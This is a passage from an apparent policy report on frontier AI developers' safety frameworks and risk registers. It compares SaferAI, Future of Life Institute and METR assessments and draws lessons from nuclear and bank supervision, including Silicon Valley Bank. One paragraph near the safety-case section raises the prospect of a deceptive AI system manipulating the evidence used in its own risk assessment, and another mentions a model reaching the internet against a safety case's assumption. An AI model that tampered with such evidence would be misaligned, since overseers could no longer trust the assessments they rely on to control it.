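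Critics answer that a commitment has value only if the company keeps it when doing so requires a sacrifice. If a company can change the rule at that point, there is no reason to expect it to act differently than it would have without the rule. Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that such promises from any developer were worthless. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter accepts that Anthropic had always said it might revise its policy as it learned, but objects that making an unconditional promise depend on competitors is a different kind of change.

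That objection seems right, and it suggests looking first at the reasons a company gives. A company may loosen a trigger because it now thinks the danger is smaller, which others can check, or because compliance costs more than it expected. The second reason may be true, and may even justify the change, but it is no evidence that the model is safer. Anthropic's reasons in February were mainly of this second kind. A developer that loosens a trigger should therefore publish its estimate of the residual risk under both the old and the new version. If experts had found that hacking attacks succeed less often than they assumed, for instance, the whole mapping in the example entry would change. Readers would have good reason to be suspicious if only the 50% limit moved, just as a model scored 48%.

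It would also help if developers published any looser trigger 60 days before it took effect and kept applying the old one to every model that had already reached the alert level. Current rules require much less. Under the EU Code, a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, but later updates have no such waiting period, and the AI Office receives them only after the company has confirmed them. California's 30-day period also starts only when the change is made. Anthropic's February policy took effect on the day the company announced it.

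The strongest protection is approval by someone who does not gain from the release. A nuclear plant that wants more than 72 hours to repair its generator must apply to the regulator for a change to its licence, and the public can request a hearing. The regulator can also let a plant briefly exceed a limit when a sudden shutdown would be no safer, but the plant cannot grant itself this exception. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The EU Code requires a company to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, but does not require the company to give them any influence.

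An AI regulator could approve changes only if it had the staff and powers to judge them. Until a regulator has both, a developer could give the task to an outside assessor and promise to publish the assessor's conclusion. These rules should apply only to changes that loosen a trigger. Having to wait 60 days and find an assessor before tightening one would slow a developer's response to warnings like the one OpenAI received in June.

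## How developers' published frameworks compare with these requirements

Several outside groups have compared developers' safety frameworks, mostly using what the companies publish. SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed. Its criteria come from Campos and colleagues, many of whom work at SaferAI, so a high score means that a framework resembles the risk management they recommend, including much of what would go into a risk register.

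### Scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored the companies that had published a framework, as they promised to do at the 2024 Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, but the criteria within a group have different weights. In risk analysis and evaluation, for example, setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% of the group's score and turning it into indicators and limits for 65%.

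On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the practice, to 100%, if nobody could reasonably ask for more. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons and weights, so a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total.

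The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

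The last column shows the best score any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would still score only 54%. That is three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, though Anthropic would gain only 20 points.

The gap is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal auditors, and some AI companies have good governance practices that the rest have not adopted. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%. SaferAI suggests that mature methods for risk analysis may not exist yet, which is consistent with experts' difficulty estimating the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe.

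There are reasons to be cautious about the 54%. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon. One of these companies, G42, came third overall, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The researchers also gave credit for having a practice regardless of its quality, so a developer could earn marks for a measurable threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

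### The criteria closest to a register

Some of the criteria correspond closely to fields in a register entry or to the register's upkeep. The medians below are calculated from SaferAI's scores for each company and rounded.

| Criterion | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| An owner for every key risk | 10% | Microsoft, 75% |
| A risk tolerance | 7% | Meta, 22% |
| Key risk indicators | 22% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, 33% |
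| Key control indicators | 17% | Google DeepMind, 38% |
| Checks that safeguards still work | 12% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% |
| A system for tracking risks over time | 25% | OpenAI and NVIDIA, 75% |
| Finding new risks after release | 8% | Meta, 63% |

The most serious gap is the lack of a risk tolerance. All twelve companies scored 0% for stating one as a numerical probability of a quantified harm, such as the example entry's 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. OpenAI gives rough numbers for the harm it counts as severe, but does not state what chance of it would be acceptable. Meta describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent in more detail, but also gives no probabilities.

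Without a tolerance, a developer cannot calculate how well its safeguards must work, so unsurprisingly no company scored above 10% for numerical limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. The tolerance also counts heavily towards SaferAI's total score. Full marks for it would have raised Anthropic's total from 34% to about 42%, with its other scores unchanged.

Most companies also had no process for finding unfamiliar risks. SaferAI gave nine of the twelve 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and gave the others no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework did better, setting up a team effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledging that its list was almost certainly incomplete, but the later version that SaferAI scored received 0%.

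Meta has the best process after release. It holds periodic exercises with experts on new threats, and it is willing to add new areas of risk and design tests for them. But SaferAI points out that Meta adds a risk only if a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that made one step much easier could already be dangerous, and a risk register could include that risk.

### Two other comparisons

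The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts the evidence it had collected up to June 3, 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. The experts graded the areas they knew, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table shows the Summer 2026 framework grades alongside SaferAI's totals and the grades in the Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

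| Company | SaferAI total | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SaferAI and the Institute both rate Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but their assessments are not fully independent. The Institute took its four indicators for frameworks and the underlying evidence from SaferAI, although the experts did their own grading. SaferAI and the Institute disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI credits Meta with more explicit commitments on threat scenarios and monitoring, and marks Google DeepMind down for promising only what the company later deems necessary.

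Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- even though, between the two assessments, the company dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute counts that decision among several retreats by leading developers, which its reviewers argue have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell what outweighed the criticism, though Anthropic's new Risk Reports may have helped. Expert discretion does have an advantage over a fixed checklist, because a reviewer can notice that a promise is worthless even if it meets every listed criterion.

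A grade also does not show that a framework exists. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, received a D- for its safety framework without having published one. It received that grade largely because of the Chinese rules it operates under. SaferAI's method excludes companies that have not published a framework.

METR compares the same twelve frameworks as SaferAI, but records which of nine common elements each contains and quotes the relevant passages. The companies look far better by this measure. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the framework. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development.

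Testing schedules show why the results differ so much. METR counts nine companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, as addressing when or how often they test their models. SaferAI gave those three 0% for testing frequency. Both findings can be correct, because SaferAI was looking for tests repeated at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power, whereas a promise to test before release can satisfy METR's description. METR's comparison is useful for finding out what developers discuss, and SaferAI's for judging how strict their commitments are.

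All three comparisons suggest that the frameworks generally make little use of measurable thresholds. METR notes that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numbers, unlike most of the others, though xAI has since removed its numerical limits. SaferAI scored eight of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less for numerical risk indicators. The Future of Life Institute recommends measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is the best supported of the criticisms because METR reached its observation without using SaferAI's criteria.

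### Four frameworks and five questions

The table below compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, and Microsoft's framework as METR described it in December 2025. We included Microsoft because it did best on ownership.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identified risks, or a chosen few? | A few: known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | A few: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A few: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A few: weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
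| Is there a baseline? | For new weapons, the AI models of 2023; for research, the past pace of progress | For weapons, the tools of 2021; for self-improvement, progress in 2024 | For weapons, a world without generative AI | For weapons, public information |
| Are risks ranked? | No order among its thresholds | Two levels within each risk, no order between risks | Two levels for some risks, no order between risks | Four levels within each risk, no order between risks |
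| Are triggers measurable? | Mostly words, with some numbers for automated research | Mostly words, with a number for self-improvement | Words, with no published scores for alerts | Words |
| Is there a named owner? | One officer for the whole policy | No owner for each risk; company leaders decide | None named | Senior executives, but no published list by risk |

All four companies select a few severe risks. Anthropic says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and handles them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This division is reasonable, but outsiders have no single list they can use to check whether a risk is missing from all of the documents.

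Several of the baselines have a date, which makes them better than the other answers suggest. Anthropic's baseline for automated research is unusually precise. The company compares the current pace of AI progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The pace has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by nine, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81. A risk owner could record the baseline pace and the current pace in a register entry and update the current pace every few months.

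Most of Anthropic's other thresholds are descriptions in words. The company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed them. This is candid and probably true for new biological weapons, since some of the most important stages have no agreed tests. It is a less convincing reason to have no numbers at all, because the company could publish a provisional score and revise it.

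Google DeepMind's framework has become less precise. The second version described automated AI research as a substantial acceleration of progress, such as twice the rate from 2020 to 2024. The third version, from September 2025, referred only to "historical rates". It also merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of the company's executives, so a reader of the framework could not tell whom to hold accountable.

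Microsoft's framework handles risk ownership best of the four. It gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risks, which SaferAI treated as naming risk owners. A register would also list which executive is accountable for each risk. SaferAI could not tell from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy whether the Responsible Scaling Officer made the risky decisions or checked the people who did.

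### Whether any developer keeps a register

No frontier developer appears to publish a risk register. None of the twelve frameworks contains one, and SaferAI found no company that published the probability and severity of the risks it had identified.

NVIDIA comes closest to saying that it keeps a risk register. Its framework describes a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that staff match to the company's assets, but the repository is not public. NVIDIA also scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, though SaferAI could not see how these scores related to particular scenarios. OpenAI earned the same 75% as NVIDIA for tracking risks, but on different evidence: it described tests that reliably show when a model has crossed a threshold. Such tests could supply one field of a register entry, but they don't show that OpenAI keeps a register.

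Cohere, which came last overall, did best at prioritising risks. It rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. Its list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which happen often enough for a company to collect records. Cohere and NVIDIA therefore have features of a register that the leading developers lack, perhaps because their frameworks cover the more ordinary risks that registers have always handled.

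Among the leading developers, Anthropic publishes the nearest substitute. Its Risk Reports describe the level of each risk they cover at a stated date, so a reader can compare two reports and see that the rating for chemical and biological weapons rose. But the reports cover only the risks that Anthropic selected, and a reader cannot use them to follow a minor risk that becomes serious.

### Internal records and public ones

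Developers can reply that a company may publish little but keep detailed internal records, in which case SaferAI's score is too low. SaferAI accepts this and adds that a score can also be too high. In July 2025, for example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing its test results. Nobody can tell whether a score is too low or too high without seeing the company's internal records.

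The law gives companies some reason to be vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking a promise in the developer's own framework, and precise promises are easier to break. SaferAI answers that frameworks are meant to create this sort of accountability. That seems right for a promise to withhold a dangerous model, but applying it to working estimates would be a mistake, because a risk owner who thinks the residual risk has doubled should be able to record that the same day without first asking a lawyer.

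SaferAI distinguishes two purposes a framework can serve. It can help a company learn, which calls for flexible language and frequent changes, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account, which calls for firm and specific promises. SaferAI concludes that present frameworks suit learning better, whereas the new laws rely on them for accountability. This mismatch is a reason to keep a register as well as a framework. A developer could use the register for learning, revising estimates as often as the evidence changed, and make fewer but firmer promises in public.

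Developers can also object that publishing a register would expose their weaknesses. If the example entry showed that 35% of misuse attempts got past the filters, and how, criminals would know what to try. This is a good reason not to publish the whole entry, but the owner's position, the date of the last review, the baseline and whether the risk had grown would be of little use to an attacker. The UK government already publishes a national register drawn from a confidential assessment, and Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed. Even SaferAI's criteria for published threat scenarios allow companies to leave out dangerous details.

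Outsiders would then have to trust the company's choice of what to leave out, which is a serious weakness if embarrassing entries look much like dangerous ones. Letting an independent reviewer read the full register would partly fix this. According to SaferAI's assessment, however, no company promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

### Safety cases as an alternative

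Some developers may prefer to argue in a safety case that a system is safe enough, instead of keeping a register. The advantage is that they must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, whereas a register can contain a figure nobody has justified.

As GovAI explains, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability to a set of required protections. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic prefers this approach because nobody can yet specify which protections will be enough. It also concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties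 should ultimately judge.

The cyberattack in the example entry shows how a risk register differs from a safety case. The register gives only the results, such as the 35% of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards. A safety case would start with the claim that the risk is below 1% and divide it into smaller claims that someone can check, such as that the safeguards' testers were at least as skilled as real criminals, and that every route to the model passes through the filters. At Anthropic, the second of these was false for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used. A reviewer who saw only the 35% would have had no particular reason to look for the fault, but one who saw the claim written out could have asked for the evidence.

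People usually write safety cases to support a decision to go ahead. They choose which risks to discuss, and they may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. A safety case also describes one system in one setting, so it is a poor way to track a risk across several models. A register, by contrast, can include a risk that nobody knows how to control, along with the name of the person responsible for addressing it.

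SaferAI also found that developers' published arguments gave little reason to believe that the safeguards planned at each level of capability would keep risk within tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it linked the security required at each level to what a thief could do with the model. It was also the only company to state that safeguards against loss of control depend on assumptions about the model, but it did not list the assumptions for each safeguard.

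Anthropic warns that AI systems might soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that a deceptive system could manipulate the evidence. It therefore wants very high standards of evidence once AI systems do that much of the work. A register would have the same problem, because its indicators come from many of the same tests. Developers would need some evidence that the models had no chance to influence, such as results from tests that outsiders design and run on separate computers.

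A developer can combine a risk register with safety cases by linking the entry for each severe risk to a safety case, and giving every important assumption in the case an owner, a regular check and a trigger. OpenAI's case for training its models in September 2026 assumed that they could not reach the internet. If its register had listed every project that relied on that assumption, staff would have known at once which ones to stop when a model reached the internet. A developer can also check the safety case against the register, and would have to explain any severe risk that the case leaves out. Minor risks, such as a stolen laptop, need only an entry because a formal argument would cost more than the loss.

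## The regulator's staff whom a register assumes

A company can keep a thorough register, back its severe entries with safety cases, and then do nothing about what they show. People outside the company can restrain it only if at least one of them has:

- access to the register and to the evidence behind it;
- enough expertise to judge that evidence;
- continuity, meaning that they follow the company long enough to notice changes;
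- the power to make the company act;
- independence from the company, and from anyone else who would like the risk overlooked.

Suppose the example entry on cyberattacks reads "0.7% a year, within tolerance". Someone who saw only that entry would not know that 35% of misuse attempts had got past the safeguards in testing. Someone who saw the test results but knew little about hacking could not tell whether the testers had tried as hard as criminals would. If a different person read the register each year, they might not notice that the developer had lowered its estimate of how likely criminals were to try. A journalist who noticed all of this could not delay a release, and an official who hoped for a job at the company might be reluctant to delay one.

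One person need not meet every condition. An outside assessor could judge the evidence and a minister could act on the assessor's advice, though information can be lost at each handover. Publicity can replace only a little of the power to act. When xAI set aside its published honesty limit for one model, critics could only point this out.

### Supervision

Governments usually try to meet these conditions through supervision, which Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes as the power to gather information from companies combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, examine a product before it goes on sale and require changes. Wills proposes a law that would bar AI companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they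 submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and help to spread good safety practices. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

A rule can require a developer to publish its test results, but someone has to write it before anyone knows which results will matter. A supervisor reading the example entry could also ask for records of failed tests, or ask engineers to show that the filters cover every route to the model.

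Discretion also makes supervision risky. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore supports supervision only where it could achieve a goal that no other kind of regulation could, and where that goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills argues that frontier AI meets this test.

Michael Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that supervision of AI developers should also be continuous and dedicated. Continuous supervision means frequent reports, regular meetings and unscheduled questions, with occasional deeper investigations. A company can prepare for a yearly inspection much more easily than for an unexpected question. The danger can also rise between releases, when a company starts using a new model internally. Dedicated supervision means that the same staff concentrate on one company and learn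 how its systems work and who really makes its decisions. Bennett treats whether they work in the company's offices as a practical matter that depends on the industry.

Assigning a team of regulatory staff to each company is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier. Teams of 20 for six companies would need 120 people, fewer than the number of resident inspectors at US nuclear sites.

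Nuclear engineers and bankers use agreed measures of risk, such as the expected frequency of reactor core damage, but AI developers have none. Bennett sees this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI supervisors would have enough expertise at first. Knowing a company well would help them ask good questions, but they would still lack a method of measuring risk, because nobody has invented one yet.

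### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two, and there were about 150 inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. An inspector visits the control room each morning and attends the plant's daily planning meeting. Inspectors also read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. They read the plant's corrective action documents too, so they can compare what the company wrote about a problem with the equipment itself.

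The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes the larger system that the resident inspectors are part of. Every quarter, a plant's owner reports performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. The NRC compares each indicator with fixed thresholds and gives it a colour. It uses the same colours for problems that inspectors find.

| Colour | Meaning for an indicator | Meaning for an inspection finding |
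|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance is as expected | Very low safety significance |
| White | Performance is outside the expected range, but the plant meets its safety objectives | Low to moderate significance |
| Yellow | The plant meets its objectives with a slightly smaller safety margin | Substantial significance |
| Red | The safety margin is significantly smaller | High significance |

Every plant also receives baseline inspections, however well it performs. Inspectors examine what the indicators do not cover, verify the figures the owner reported, and review how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems. An AI regulator could do the same with a risk register by repeating a few of the developer's tests and checking whether the developer was right to close the entries it closed.

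An "action matrix" then determines the regulator's response to the results. It has five columns, and a reactor with worse results moves to a column that brings closer scrutiny. The responses range from an extra inspection to steps such as suspending the plant's licence. For example, the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* lists Salem 2, a reactor that moved from the first column to the second because of a single white indicator from 2016 and received a supplemental inspection.

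Under the previous system, the NRC often watched reactors without acting. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, reports in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the NRC rated reactors only about every two years, and that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on a watch list. Under the matrix, the NRC rates every reactor each quarter and has to respond when the colours change.

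AI regulators could not copy all of this soon. The NRC set no yellow or red threshold for some indicators because it could not tie them directly to data on risk, and most AI indicators would have the same problem. But a regulator does not need such data to require an extra inspection whenever a developer crosses an alert level it set for itself.

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted for a leaner programme on March 25, 2026. The programme and other changes, some of them still proposals at the time, together cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reported before the vote that the resident inspectors would stay. In the article, a senior NRC official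 defends the cuts, saying that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning no longer find much, but an unnamed colleague says that inspectors have found significant problems the plants missed.

Both could be right. Inspectors may find little because plants manage these areas well, and plants may do so partly because they expect inspections. The NRC will learn more about how far each is true after it cuts the hours, but the evidence will be hard to interpret. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners also changed the criteria for deciding which findings are more than minor.

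### Dedicated teams at banks

Bank supervisors work mainly through documents and meetings. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each bank with $100 billion or more in assets. The team meets the bank's managers regularly, sometimes weekly, and reads their internal risk reports. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, which cover the same topic at several banks so that supervisors can compare them.

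When supervisors find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Serious weaknesses can lead to an enforcement agreement. According to Bennett, each of the eight largest US banking groups had a supervisory team of 15 to 20 people in 2014. Smaller banks received much less attention. Before Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets, a single examiner might have two or three weeks to review its interest rate risk, its investments and sometimes its access to cash.

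### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had extensive access to Silicon Valley Bank, but it still collapsed on March 10, 2023. The bank held large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, a day after the bank announced that it had sold investments and needed new capital, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

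The bank regularly measured an indicator for this risk, which estimated how much its net worth would fall if interest rates rose, and had set a limit for it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review of the collapse, shows that the indicator exceeded its limit for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. The bank reported the breaches to a committee of its board, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that managers had told the full board.

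In April 2022, the bank lowered the indicator by changing its assumption about how long customers would leave their money in their accounts. In a simplified example with invented figures, a bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, so its net worth is $10 billion. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, its assets lose 4% of their value, or $4 billion. The bank also gains on its deposits, because it can keep paying customers the old, lower rate until they move their money. If they stay for about two years, the gain is roughly 2% of $90 billion, or $1.8 billion. The bank's net worth then falls by $2.2 billion, or 22%, which is over its limit of 15%.

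Suppose the bank now assumes that customers will stay for three years. The gain on deposits rises to $2.7 billion, and the estimated loss falls to $1.3 billion, or 13%. The bank is back within its limit, although it has sold no bonds and its customers have not committed to staying.

Silicon Valley Bank's indicator exceeded its limit again as rates kept rising and customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest. In the same year, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

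The bank treated its cash reserves similarly. It ran a stress test that compared the money customers might withdraw in a crisis with the money the bank could raise. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a 30-day shortfall of about $18 billion. In October, managers changed two of the test's methods, which together reduced the cash required by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they made the changes, but concluded that changing a model's assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

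The owner of the example entry could do the same. If 60% of misuse attempts got past the safeguards, the residual risk would be 1.2% a year, above the tolerance of 1%. Lowering the estimated chance of an attempt by a capable group from 20% to 15% would reduce the estimated residual risk to 0.9% without preventing any attacks. A supervisor should therefore look hardest at changes in assumptions that bring an entry back within its limit, and ask what new evidence prompted them.

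Supervisors at the Federal Reserve saw most of these problems as they developed.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | The interest rate indicator was over its limit in three yearly examinations | Issued no formal finding on interest rate risk until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | The bank had serious weaknesses in how it managed its access to cash | Issued six findings, but still rated this area satisfactory the next August |
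| May 2022 | The board's oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate | Issued three urgent findings and lowered the management rating in August |
| Autumn 2022 | The stress test showed large shortfalls, and the bank had loosened its assumptions | Planned to check the assumptions in a 2023 review |
| December 2022 | Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

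After the August downgrade, supervisors also began writing an enforcement agreement. It was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later.

### Why the supervisors acted late

The Federal Reserve's review gives several reasons for the delay. A new team took over in 2021, a few months after its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory, and was reluctant to reverse that rating without more evidence. The bank was profitable, which made its poor risk management seem less urgent. Staff also felt pressure from policymakers to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no formal policy required it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach "too deliberative".

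The Federal Reserve was also short of supervisors. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervisory workforce shrank by 3% while US banking sector assets grew by 37%. Senior officials had approved 20 people for the new team supervising the bank, but it had only 15 in December 2022.

Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that supervisors were assertive rather than timid, but concentrated on the wrong things, namely compliance processes and minor risks. The findings give this some support. Of the 31 open when the bank closed, about half concerned computer systems, data and suppliers, six concerned access to cash, and only one concerned interest rate risk. But supervisors had noticed the interest rate problem three years in a row without issuing a finding, so the Federal Reserve's explanation seems right as well. The supervisors had in effect compiled a long register of the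 bank's faults without ranking them well.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. Its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the review quickly and with hindsight, though none had directly supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that supervision had been inadequate, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*.

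Supervisors therefore met the access condition best. They had little expertise until 2021, the change of team disrupted their knowledge of the bank, and they were slow to use their powers. Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, the Ohio reactor where leaking acid ate into the steel lid. The NRC had resident inspectors there, and in late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

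### Capture, secrecy and arbitrary decisions

Regulatory capture means that regulators come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. According to Bennett, officials may go easy on a company because they hope it will hire them, or may gradually adopt its outlook because they spend their days with its staff. Dedicated supervision increases both dangers, and AI companies can pay far more than governments do.

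The NRC has worried about its resident inspectors' objectivity since the programme began. It discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, requires them to disclose earlier relationships, and moves them after at most seven years. Wills suggests further measures for AI, including a wait of several years before a supervisor can work for a supervised company and a five-year limit on supervising any one company.

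Such limits sacrifice some expertise and continuity. If a team of 15 replaced three people a year, nobody would stay longer than five years, and the average member would have followed the company for two and a half. That loss seems acceptable. Replacing the whole team at once would be much worse, as the change at Silicon Valley Bank suggests.

These measures do little against pressure from higher up in government. Nilsen reports that the White House budget office can now review and approve the NRC's reactor safety rules. She quotes former NRC chair Allison MacFarlane as saying that the US no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. MacFarlane points to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator. An NRC spokesperson did not comment on the loss of independence but defended the inspection cuts as based on extensive evidence.

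Promising confidentiality makes companies more candid with supervisors, but it also makes capture harder to detect, because the public cannot tell whether the supervisors are doing their job. The Federal Reserve normally keeps its findings about banks confidential, so a depositor in 2022 could not have looked up the 31 findings on Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve later released them only because of the exceptional circumstances.

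Publishing everything about a troubled bank could start the run that supervisors want to prevent. The NRC has less reason to fear this, and publishes each plant's colour ratings and inspection reports on its website, except for security details that might help an attacker. AI developers have no depositors, so an AI regulator could reasonably follow the NRC's example. Supervisors who hold a developer's secrets would also attract hackers. Bennett proposes that they examine models at the company's offices and not take copies away.

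The opposite worry is that supervisors will use their discretion arbitrarily. A company may not know what will satisfy them, and an overcautious official could block a useful product. The action matrix reduces this problem because plant owners know in advance how the regulator will respond to a white or yellow result. Requiring more proof before officials act also protects companies, but at Silicon Valley Bank it contributed to the delay. One compromise is to require more proof for more serious actions. A supervisor could limit access to a model's hacking features for 30 days on reasonable suspicion. Before imposing a permanent ban, the supervisor would need strong evidence, and the company would have a right of appeal.

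### Doing without a regulator

Many companies keep risk registers that no regulator reads, and their managers evidently find them useful. One could argue that the board, a chief risk officer and internal auditors can do the job better than outsiders. Supervision would then be unjustified by Wills's own test, because a less intrusive approach would achieve the same goal.

Internal audit is the strongest part of this case. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who work for the company but report directly to its board and are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. They could audit an AI developer at three levels: the model's own behaviour, the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, and the company's decision-making. Tests of a model go out of date quickly because users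 keep finding new ways around its safeguards. The surrounding systems change more slowly, so an audit of them stays useful for longer.

An audit of those systems might well have caught the eleven-month filter fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and an internal team could have done it without giving outsiders access to the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers yet cover company-wide controls of this kind. Internal auditors could start checking these controls now, without waiting for a new law.

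Silicon Valley Bank, however, had all three internal safeguards. Its internal auditors had reported faults in the interest rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. The group meant to challenge the business's decisions mostly collaborated with the business. Supervisors and the bank concluded that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The officer then left in April 2022, and the post stayed empty until December. The board did not recognise how weak the bank's risk management was until supervisors, who were themselves slow to act, began pointing it out in late 2021.

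Internal staff can supply access, continuity and much of the expertise, probably better than a regulator can. But they cannot overrule a board that has decided to accept a risk, and they depend on the company for their jobs. The bank's shareholders had a strong reason to want its risks under control, since a collapse could wipe out their investment, but its internal safeguards still failed. An AI developer's owners have less incentive to control its risks, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from an epidemic or a large cyberattack. A board could therefore serve its shareholders well and still accept more risk than the public would.

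Regulators rely heavily on internal controls. The NRC's inspectors check how well a plant finds its own problems because they could never find them all themselves, and bank supervisors use the work of internal auditors. An AI developer that already had good auditors would be easier to supervise. Its auditors would also have more influence if managers knew that a supervisor might read the audit reports and ask why nobody had acted on them.

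## Whether AI regulators have such staff and powers

No AI regulator yet meets all five conditions. The EU AI Office comes closest, because it can read developers' confidential documents and order changes to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute is better known for its testing, but it cannot compel a company to do anything. The table shows the position of four bodies in December 2026. "On paper" means that a law or agreement provides for something that is not yet proven in practice.

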